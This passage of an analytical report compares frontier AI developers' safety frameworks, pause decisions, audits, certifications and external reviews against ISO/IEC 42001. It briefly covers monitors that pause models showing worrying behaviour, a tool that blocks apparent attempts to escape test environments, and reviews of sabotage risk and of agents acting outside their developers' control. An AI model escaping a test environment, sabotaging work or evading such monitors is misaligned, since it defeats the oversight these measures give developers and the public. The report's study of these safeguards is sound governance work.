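The table also leaves a large gap where a competitor is close behind and its safety is poor or unknown. Neither of the first two rows applies then, so Anthropic has no firm duty to delay. The collective action argument describes this situation, so the gap follows from the company's reasoning. This situation may also be the usual one. Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to get clear evidence that nobody else is close.

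The definition of "highly capable" has mattered more since Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold on the basis of a forecast. The first row covers models that the company "will imminently develop", so a forecast can be enough to include a model. The condition about competitors must also be met.

Under clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, whose note on external issues mentions the competitive landscape, a developer could record how close its rivals are and what safeguards they have. Top management would then consider changes in those issues at each review under clause 9.3. But clause 4.1 does not tie an issue to any action, so the promise to delay would have to go elsewhere, such as in the criteria under clause 8.1, with a reference to the record of competitors' positions.

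An auditor could check that the record existed, that someone updated it on time, and that the company delayed when the record showed it should. The auditor could not easily check whether the record was right, because the rival holds the best evidence about its own unreleased models. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to determine which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. A developer that wanted a stronger rule could reverse the burden of proof and commit to delaying unless it has evidence that a competitor is close.

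### Stop and delay rules at other developers

OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet the standard for that level. As worded, this requirement applies whether or not OpenAI is ahead of its competitors.

OpenAI does account for competitors in another provision, which lets it lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. A careless rival can loosen Anthropic's rule too, because Anthropic's delays can end when a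 competitor catches up.

| Developer and version | What the company holds back | When it may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Development and deployment of highly capable models, in two situations that depend on competitors | When it can make a strong argument about risk or loses its lead; in the other situation, when it matches its competitors' protection |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Deployment at the High level; further development as well at the Critical level | When it judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
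| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Deployment of a model past a critical capability level | When it judges the residual risk acceptable |
| Meta, 2025 edition | Release at the high-risk level; development at the critical level | When mitigations have brought the risk down |

Google DeepMind's rule is the closest to clause 6.1.3. Meta's 2025 edition is more direct. Under it, Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, if it could not mitigate the risk. Meta would withhold release of a model that gives significant help with such a scenario but does not uniquely enable it.

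These rules all rely on the company's own judgement that a risk is acceptable or a safeguard sufficient. But OpenAI's and Meta's rules for the most dangerous models require work to stop until the company can justify continuing, while clause 6.1.3 allows work to continue as long as a manager approves the residual risk.

Pausing a model's particular activity is a much smaller step and requires less judgement. OpenAI, which paused some training in 2026, also introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the system triggers an automatic pause, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic described a similar tool that blocks an apparent attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer could include either rule under clause 8.1 almost unchanged,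 and an auditor could compare the time of each alert with the time of the pause. But these tools don't determine whether the company should build or release the next model.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. News reports often merged this with a separate delay in training. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's release. Nolan (2026) described the delay in training, but under the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The passages of the essay quoted in these and other articles describe several separate measures.

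| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves its misuse classifiers |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory |
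| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later models' capabilities | The first 14 days after training, as an experiment |

The release pause has a condition for ending but no fixed date. Anthropic had found that its classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches but didn't affect models already on the market. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, remained available.

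The evidence suggests that management took these measures at its own discretion, not because a written pause condition required them. None of the situations in Appendix A clearly applied. The policy promises classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones, but the company was now asking for something better. It also said, when writing about the training delay, that it had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the steps as voluntary.

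The timing supports the same conclusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Version 3.4 of its policy was in force then and still in mid-November, so the same text was compatible with continuing in August and pausing in the autumn. Since April, the policy has stated that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even where Appendix A does not apply, which permits a pause of this kind without requiring one. Anthropic may have an internal written standard for its classifiers, in which case the release pause followed a rule that outsiders can't see.

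The advantage of discretion here is that it let Anthropic act on a weakness its published conditions didn't cover. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. The disadvantage is that the same managers can end the pause when they choose, and outsiders have no agreed test for whether the classifiers have improved enough.

It is also hard to tell how much the training delay achieves. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland uses a model to estimate that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day waiting period could matter more. He estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks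 and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that such a public claim would be dangerous to fake because an employee might expose it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could investigate more directly if the management system's scope included training. The auditor could examine the original schedule, the decision to change it and the records of computer use to see whether Anthropic had planned a run for November.

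Anthropic may soon put more of this in writing. Its October 19 roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the framework sets conditions for starting a training run, and Anthropic adopts it for its own work, the company could use those conditions as criteria under clause 8.1. An auditor could not check Anthropic's work against a framework that only recommends rules to governments.

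## Who decides, who reviews, and can a framework be weakened without breaching the standard?

Every rule in a frontier safety framework, including a pause condition, binds a company only while the people who can change it leave it in place. Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management has the power to change the rules, whereas the frameworks often divide that power among several offices.

### Who holds the authority

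Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibility for ensuring that the AI management system conforms to the standard and for reporting to top management on how well it performs. One person can hold both responsibilities.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is already responsible for implementing the company's policy, could easily take on these duties. The officer approves decisions about model development and deployment, checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy, and oversees whether the work has enough resources. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and makes judgement calls about what it means.

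The chief executive and the officer make the final decision on each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the Trust as controlling the board and expects the company's planned share sale to put increasing pressure on that structure.

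The standard defines a governing body as the people accountable for an organisation's performance and conformance, and a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists boards, board committees and trustees as examples. Clauses 4 to 10 assign no task to a governing body, so approval by a board or trust gets the grade "room for it". The general risk management standards, ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, are clearer. Ziosi and colleagues explain that under these standards top management is accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies are accountable for overseeing that work.

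OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders from across the company, only makes recommendations to the company's leadership, so the leadership is what the standard calls "top management". The board's Safety and Security Committee has an oversight role.

Google's AGI Safety Council sits inside a much larger company, and Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to allocate responsibility in such a structure. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this. If the management system covers only part of an organisation, "top management" means the people who direct that part. Google could therefore seek a certificate for Google DeepMind alone, with Google DeepMind's leaders as top management. But executives elsewhere in Google, outside the management system, might still control budgets or launch dates.

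The standard also lets a company choose how to group its safety staff. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Constantin (2026) argued in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. Either a single team or several separate ones could conform to clause 5.3. But clause 6.3 requires an organisation to carry out changes to its management system in a planned manner, so an auditor could ask who took over each of the team's duties and when.

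### Monitoring, internal audit and management review

Clause 9 requires three kinds of check, and the frameworks have something close to each.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | Nearest practice in a framework | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Decide what to measure, how and when, and evaluate how well the management system performs | Anthropic grades its progress on its Frontier Safety Roadmap; OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard | An evaluation of the whole system, not only of goals and safeguards |
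| 9.2 | Audit the system at planned intervals | Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy | A schedule, a method and impartial auditors |
| 9.3 | Have top management review the system at planned intervals | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report every three to six months | Audit results, trends in nonconformities and progress on earlier actions |

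One of Anthropic's Roadmap goals, to match its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, would make a good record under clause 9.1. When the company set the goal in February 2026, it chose a deadline of January 1, 2027, and decided to measure the result with a report comparing its findings with the participants'. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system, compared it with bug bounties run between April 20 and September 11, and completed the goal on October 6. The original wording remains in a public archive, so anyone can check that the company did not later make the goal easier.

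Internal audit is the weakest match. Anthropic doesn't specify how often its internal reviews take place or who conducts them. OpenAI's internal governance measures include decision-making, openness to staff and the handling of noncompliance, but not a periodic audit. Clause 9.2 requires the company to choose auditors and run audits so that the process is objective and impartial. The Responsible Scaling Officer could not credibly audit decisions he or she had approved, and the testers could not audit their own tests. Researchers from another team or an outside auditor might do the audit instead. The yearly third-party review of procedures that Anthropic's policy calls for could cover part of the work.

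A Risk Report is also different from a management review because it covers the danger from models, while the review covers whether the company's way of managing that danger works. If three Risk Reports in a row rated the risk as low but the tests behind each finished late, all three ratings might be correct, but the repeated delays would still belong in the management review.

### What most frameworks leave out

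Clause 7.1 requires an organisation to determine and provide the resources its management system needs. People responsible for safety can do little without staff and computing power, but Ziosi and colleagues found that most frameworks were ambiguous about resources or didn't address them. Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of overseeing resources, though neither its policy nor the standard specifies an amount.

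Clause 7.2, on competence, requires the developer to decide what its assessors need to know, make sure they know it, and keep evidence of this. A test on biological weapons, for example, might need a virologist who can tell whether a model's instructions would work. Anthropic describes in some detail the expertise it wants from outside reviewers, but refers to its own assessors only as "internal subject matter experts".

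Clause 7.5 requires the developer to control its documents through suitable review and approval, protection against improper changes, and a record of versions. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and a changelog. OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. The clause also applies to less visible documents that the management system needs, such as the question set for a hacking test. If someone removed the hardest questions a week before the test, the version history should show who did it and who approved it.

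### How staff can raise concerns

Control A.3.3 in Annex A calls for a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system at any stage of its life. The guidance in Annex B recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, qualified staff with the power to investigate, timely escalation to management, and protection from reprisals. It also recommends opening the process to contractors.

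Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of its policy has most of these features. Staff can report anonymously or by name, and can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This protection is important because the officer also interprets the policy and approves models under it. In March 2026 Anthropic also announced a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations.

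Some of Anthropic's promises go further than the guidance in Annex B. Its board receives quarterly updates on reports, whether or not the company has substantiated them. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (which forbid criticism of a company) to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

The process is narrower than the control. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that Anthropic's policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. An engineer who believes a model is dangerous even though every test and approval followed the rules has no breach to report, but the concern falls within A.3.3. OpenAI's channel is a little wider, since employees can also use it to raise concerns about how the company implements its framework. Anthropic may handle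 concerns that don't involve a breach elsewhere, and a developer could satisfy the control by accepting both kinds of report in one place.

A company could exclude A.3.3 from its statement of applicability, but a frontier developer would struggle to find a convincing reason.

### Anthropic's 2024 review of its own shortfalls

In October 2024, a year after adopting its policy, Anthropic published four ways it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements and judged that all four posed minimal risk. If the policy had been part of an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, each confirmed breach would have been a nonconformity under clause 10.2. The company would have had to correct the problem, deal with its consequences, look for the cause and for similar cases, and later check whether its corrective action had worked.

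| Shortfall | Anthropic's response | What clause 10.2 would also call for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations finished three days after the three-month interval ended | Clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months | A check on whether the delay affected any decision about a model |
| Testers replaced placeholder tasks in the autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, which arguably required an update | Resolved the ambiguity and said it would clarify others proactively | A search for similar ambiguities in other parts of the policy |
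| Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques | Disclosed the gaps in an internal report and began tracking them systematically | The reason for the gaps, and a decision on whether to repeat the tests |
| Tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer below a threshold | Used observations and rough predictions instead, and changed the policy to reflect this | Another way of controlling the risk that the buffer addressed |

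The missing elicitation techniques could matter far more than a delay of three days. One of them was best-of-N sampling, in which testers let a model try a task several times and keep its best answer. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. A test that allows one attempt could therefore make a dangerous model look fairly weak, though Anthropic thought the risk of substantial error was low. Tracking the gaps is useful but doesn't reveal their cause. The testers may have lacked time, training or a checklist, and each would call for a different corrective action.

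Anthropic responded to the late evaluations and the missing buffer by changing the rule. Clause 10.2 allows this, because the possible responses it lists include changes to the management system. A rule can itself cause a nonconformity if it is impossible to follow or gives people a reason to do poor work. Anthropic explained that the three extra days had allowed better elicitation, and that its techniques could not produce confident predictions about a buffer.

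An auditor could accept both explanations and still question the size of the change. The evaluations were three days late, but Anthropic added about 90 days to the interval. Its broader reason was that frequent deadlines had crowded out thorough testing. Under clause 10.2, the company would have to review whether the longer interval had produced better tests.

The two changes also affect each other. With a sixfold buffer, a model's effective compute could grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the threshold. Anthropic stopped requiring a fixed-size buffer when it allowed more months between tests. Each change may have been reasonable alone, but an auditor could ask whether anyone had assessed them together.

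Rewriting a rule doesn't erase an earlier breach, because an auditor compares what a company did with the version in force at the time. Anthropic properly reported its shortfalls under the old policy when it introduced the new one. Publishing them went beyond the standard, since clause 10.2 requires only internal records.

### Can a weaker rule count as an improvement?

Clause 10.1 requires an organisation to continually improve the "suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of its AI management system. The standard's list of definitions doesn't include suitability or adequacy. In ordinary use, a suitable system fits the organisation's circumstances, and an adequate one does enough.

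Effectiveness does have a definition, but it measures an organisation against its own plans, so a developer can appear more effective while doing less. A developer that completes nine of twelve planned assessments in a year has carried out 75% of its plan. If it plans only six the next year and completes them all, the figure rises to 100%, although it has done three fewer assessments.

There is a good case for counting some weaker rules as improvements. A threshold set too low can tie up staff in guarding against a danger that a model doesn't pose, as Anthropic concluded about its early threshold for autonomous replication. Raising such a threshold makes the management system more suitable and may free people for more urgent work. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also includes guidance that a company should review its AI policy when business circumstances, the law or technology change.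 On this reading, even removing Anthropic's pause commitment could count as an improvement if the company showed that the commitment no longer suited a competitive industry.

The stricter reading starts from the standard's definition of continual improvement as recurring activity "to enhance performance", where performance means a measurable result. Making a target easier doesn't enhance the result. Clause 10.1 also joins its three qualities with "and", so a company could not trade adequacy for a better fit with its business. Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to plan how it will prevent or reduce undesired effects, so a company that drops a safeguard without replacing it would have to explain how its system still prevents or reduces them.

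The text better supports the more permissive reading, mainly because clause 10.1 applies to the management system as a whole and not to each change. A company could drop a rule as a planned change under clause 6.3, without calling that an improvement, and show improvement elsewhere, for instance in its audits. The stricter reading is more persuasive when a company weakens its rules repeatedly. If it had loosened them for several years and had no other evidence of improvement, an auditor could reasonably find that it had not met clause 10.1.

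Anthropic's recent revisions are mixed in this respect. Version 3.2 of its policy, in April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers over outside reviews. Version 3.4, in July, guaranteed access to a fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a reasonable security measure, but it means fewer employees can tell whether the public version leaves out something important.

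To weaken a rule without breaching the standard, a developer would need records like these.

| Record | Clause | What an auditor could object to |
|---|---|---|
| The old and new wording, with dates and approval | 7.5 | Staff applied the weaker rule before anyone approved it |
| The decision to change the rule and the evidence behind it | 6.3 and 9.3 | The only evidence is that the company kept missing the old target |
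| A new risk assessment, if the change is significant | 8.2 | Nobody assessed the danger that the old rule controlled |
| A revised treatment plan and acceptance of the residual risk | 6.1.3 | No designated manager accepted the additional risk |
| An updated list of the outside expectations that the system addresses | 4.2 | The list still includes the commitment that the company has dropped |

With these records in order, an auditor could not object merely because the new threshold was higher, but could object if the threshold served as a risk criterion and was now too high to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

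Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy is stricter than clause 6.3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board must approve it in consultation with the Trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the date it takes effect and log the differences. For its Roadmap, Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't achieve it. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such rule, but Anthropic's covers only the Roadmap, and an auditor would find it hard to prove a breach.

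A framework can also become inadequate because a company updates it too slowly. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical capability. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI still described the update as future work, although it had already determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Clause 10.1 sets no deadline for improvements. A developer could set its own deadline by requiring the update before continuing work on such a model.

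A developer could require a notice period for changes that weaken a rule. It might publish the change 90 days before it takes effect and keep the old rule for any model already in training. Managers could still correct a bad threshold, but they could not raise it in the week a finished model crossed it. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the publication date with the training records.

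## What would a certificate check, compared with the frameworks' own outside reviews and publications?

A certification auditor can check whether a developer follows its framework only if the certificate's scope covers both the framework and the work it governs. Public descriptions of frontier developers' certificates rarely make clear whether it does. Some developers also let outsiders judge their risk assessments directly, which a certification auditor does not do.

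### What a certification auditor examines

A certification auditor compares a company's practice with clauses 4 to 10 and with the rules in the company's own management system. The first audit normally has two stages. In the first stage, the auditor reads the main documents, such as the scope, the risk criteria and the statement of applicability. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and inspects records. If the auditor finds a serious nonconformity in the records, the company must correct it before getting a certificate. Certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, a page about that company's own certification.

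If a framework were part of the system, the auditor might pick one model and trace it from its first risk assessment to its release. The records should show that the tests came before the approval, that the right manager accepted the residual risk, and that staff applied the safeguards in the treatment plan. The auditor would not rerun the tests or decide whether the public should have to bear the remaining risk.

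Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company carried out 60 risk assessments in a year and skipped a required approval in three of them. An auditor who picked ten at random would have a 57% chance of missing all three. A frontier developer releases far fewer than 60 major models a year, so its auditor could examine every release, though perhaps not every internal version.

EY CertifyPoint (2023) stated this limit in a certificate it issued to Google under a different ISO standard, for energy management. Because certification relies on samples, the certificate is not meant to give "any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. Google (2024) claimed much more for ISO/IEC 42001, writing that it "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". An auditor can establish that Google followed a conforming process for Gemini, but whether the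 outcome was responsible depends heavily on the criteria and controls Google chose. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

### The certificates that developers hold

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on January 13, 2025. The audit firm Schellman issued it under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which oversees certification bodies. The announcement mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy only as earlier work that the certification builds on. On a support page, Anthropic lists the certificate under its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms an ISO/IEC 42001 entry, created or renewed that October, but gives no scope. None of these pages shows whether the certificate covers training new models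 or research inside the company.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a broader scope, with an ISO/IEC 42001 system that covers its consumer and business products and models in its role as "an AI producer and AI provider". In ISO's vocabulary, a producer designs and develops AI, so this wording also covers work done before a finished product is sold. It is still unclear whether the scope includes a model that is not yet part of a product, and OpenAI's safeguards for the Critical level have to begin at that stage.

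Customers would struggle to find out more from OpenAI's other compliance pages. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products each of several audits covers, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The front page of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certificates but not this one.

Google and Amazon name particular services. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced the certification in December 2024. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its own in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

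| Company | Scope as the company describes it | Is the safety framework part of that description? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed under commercial products | No |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | No |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | No |
| Amazon | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | No |

A company's internal documents may include a framework that its public description omits. But the gap between products and model development matters, because Google DeepMind, which applies Google's frontier framework, does not appear in the list of certified services. If Google DeepMind's training and testing lie outside the certificate's scope, the team behind the Gemini app might treat the model much like a component from a supplier. The auditor could then ask what the team had required of Google DeepMind without examining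 how Google DeepMind decided that the model was safe to release.

A scope statement can be much more informative than these. A-LIGN, another certification body, issued the software company Automation Anywhere a certificate that identifies the products, the cloud systems that host them, and the departments involved, from engineering to legal. A frontier developer could define its scope as the training, testing, internal use and release of every model under its safety framework, and name the research and security teams that do the work. Customers would then know that the certificate covered the framework, but not whether the framework's thresholds were adequate.

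### Two further checks in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic provides for a yearly third-party review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and separately for external reviews of its Risk Reports.

| | Certification audit | Yearly procedural review | External review of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | At certification, then yearly, with renewal after three years | About once a year | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review |
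| What the reviewer sees | A sample of records and staff within the scope | The policy does not specify | The report, with only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect the company's legal rights |
| What the reviewer judges | Conformity with the clauses and the company's own rules | Whether the company kept its main procedural commitments | The evidence, the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions |
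| What the public receives | The certificate, but usually not the audit report | The policy promises nothing | A written review, although one requested by the Trust may stay private |

The procedural review is the closest to a certification audit. Anthropic limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so, like a certification audit, it would pass a Risk Report that appeared on time with both required signatures but reached a poor conclusion. If Anthropic put its whole policy inside a certified management system, one auditor could probably do both the review and the audit. The company would have to make sure the yearly surveillance audits covered its main commitments, because an auditor working from samples might otherwise leave some for another year.

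An external reviewer's job, unlike a certification auditor's, is to judge the strength of a developer's arguments. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's February report for relying on a small staff survey. An auditor could raise a similar point under clause 6.1.2, but would need to know a lot about AI research to recognise the problem. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have that knowledge, including knowledge of how tests can mislead.

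The policy's independence rules are also strict for a voluntary document. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval. A company seeking certification normally chooses and pays its own auditor, and accreditation is the main protection against a lenient one.

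External review is compulsory only for a report on highly capable models, and only if outsiders cannot meaningfully assess its conclusions from the public version. This makes some sense, because the reviewer can check evidence that readers cannot see. But most readers cannot check a long technical argument even when nothing has been removed, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. The Trust's power to request a review is therefore an important safeguard.

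The policy is less precise in its plan for automated research, which includes Risk Reports "subject to external review" with no condition about redactions. According to a footnote, the plan only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower trigger appears to apply. An auditor would want the company to confirm which trigger applies before a dispute arises.

### How the outside reviews have worked

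Anthropic has obtained several external reviews without waiting for the trigger that makes them compulsory. METR received an unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For its work on the February Risk Report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

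The reviewers' freedom to publish has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report using only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but readers had to rely on the company's restraint. The policy's own terms for an external review are better because they require reviewers to protect confidential information but otherwise leave them free to publish.

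On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a stronger arrangement, in which a METR team has access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

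Even when a reviewer has deep access, the public may not see the evidence. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its November assessment, but not most of the evidence, which Anthropic redacted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Readers still have to trust METR, much as they would a certification auditor, but they learn what it concluded and where it disagreed with the company.

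The timing of outside reviews is another weakness. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August 14 report 67 and 83 days after the report came out. Under its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but it doesn't require this, and the request may not have applied to these voluntary reviews. The second review covered models as of July 15, and METR published it four days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. That would make the reviews more useful to the people deciding what to do about a model.

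### Outside checks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI leaves more to its own discretion. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it works with outside testers if suitable ones are available and it decides that a release warrants deeper testing of a model's capabilities. A similar provision covers tests of safeguards, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion. The framework sets no yearly schedule for these checks and does not commit OpenAI to publishing their findings.

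Google DeepMind also relies mainly on its own judgement, as the critique of version 3.1 of its framework pointed out.

Both companies have nevertheless let an outsider examine some of their work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might operate outside their control. METR published the results and reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The assessment was a one-off, so it gives the public no assurance about models built later.

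The companies may soon do more of this. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". As Anthropic describes the pledge, an ordinary certification audit might satisfy it, though such an audit would reveal far less about a model's dangers than METR's reviews do.

### Promises to publish and to inform governments

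Clause 7.4 requires a company to decide what it will communicate about its AI management system, when, how and to whom. It doesn't require the company to tell the public about dangerous capabilities. Annex A adds a control on communicating incidents to users (A.8.4) and another on working out what the company must report to interested parties (A.8.5).

| Promise in a framework | Nearest provision | Grade |
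|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | 7.4 | Room for it |
| Anthropic discloses each redaction and aims to justify it briefly | 7.4 | Room for it |
| Anthropic reports noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described | 7.4 and A.8.4 | Room for it |
| Anthropic investigates reported breaches of its policy, corrects confirmed ones and keeps a record | 10.2 | Required, if the policy is part of the management system |
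| Anthropic identifies the most worrying routes to novel chemical and biological weapons and shares them with policymakers | 7.4 and A.8.5 | Room for it |
| OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for major releases | 7.4 | Room for it |
| Google DeepMind aims to tell authorities about a model that poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety (2025 edition) | 7.4 and A.8.5 | Room for it |

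Anthropic accepts legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as the main reasons for a redaction. An external reviewer must then assess whether the redactions fairly balance these reasons against society's interest in transparency. ISO/IEC 42001 has no similar test. A certification auditor can read confidential records, but has no duty to tell anyone outside the company if its public statements omit an important fact.

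*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a company blog post about the report, discloses an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The gap affected the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A certification auditor who visits yearly could miss a gap that long if it opened just after one visit and closed before the next.

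If the treatment plan had required those classifiers, the gap would have been a nonconformity, but clause 10.2 would not have required a public announcement. A plan for communicating incidents under control A.8.4 might not have led to one either, because that control concerns users, and the people at risk from a biological attack may never have used the model. Anthropic's framework is stronger here because its public reports regularly cover such departures, but the next report may be months away. A developer could write a shorter deadline for serious failures into its incident communication plan.

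### Scoring what the frameworks contain

Outsiders can also judge a framework's content without access to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers, from SaferAI, took the criteria from the organisation's earlier work on risk tolerances and indicators, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries.

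They grouped the criteria into four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each area counts for a quarter of the total, but within an area the researchers give more weight to the criteria they think are more important. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it addresses it moderately with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

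| | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

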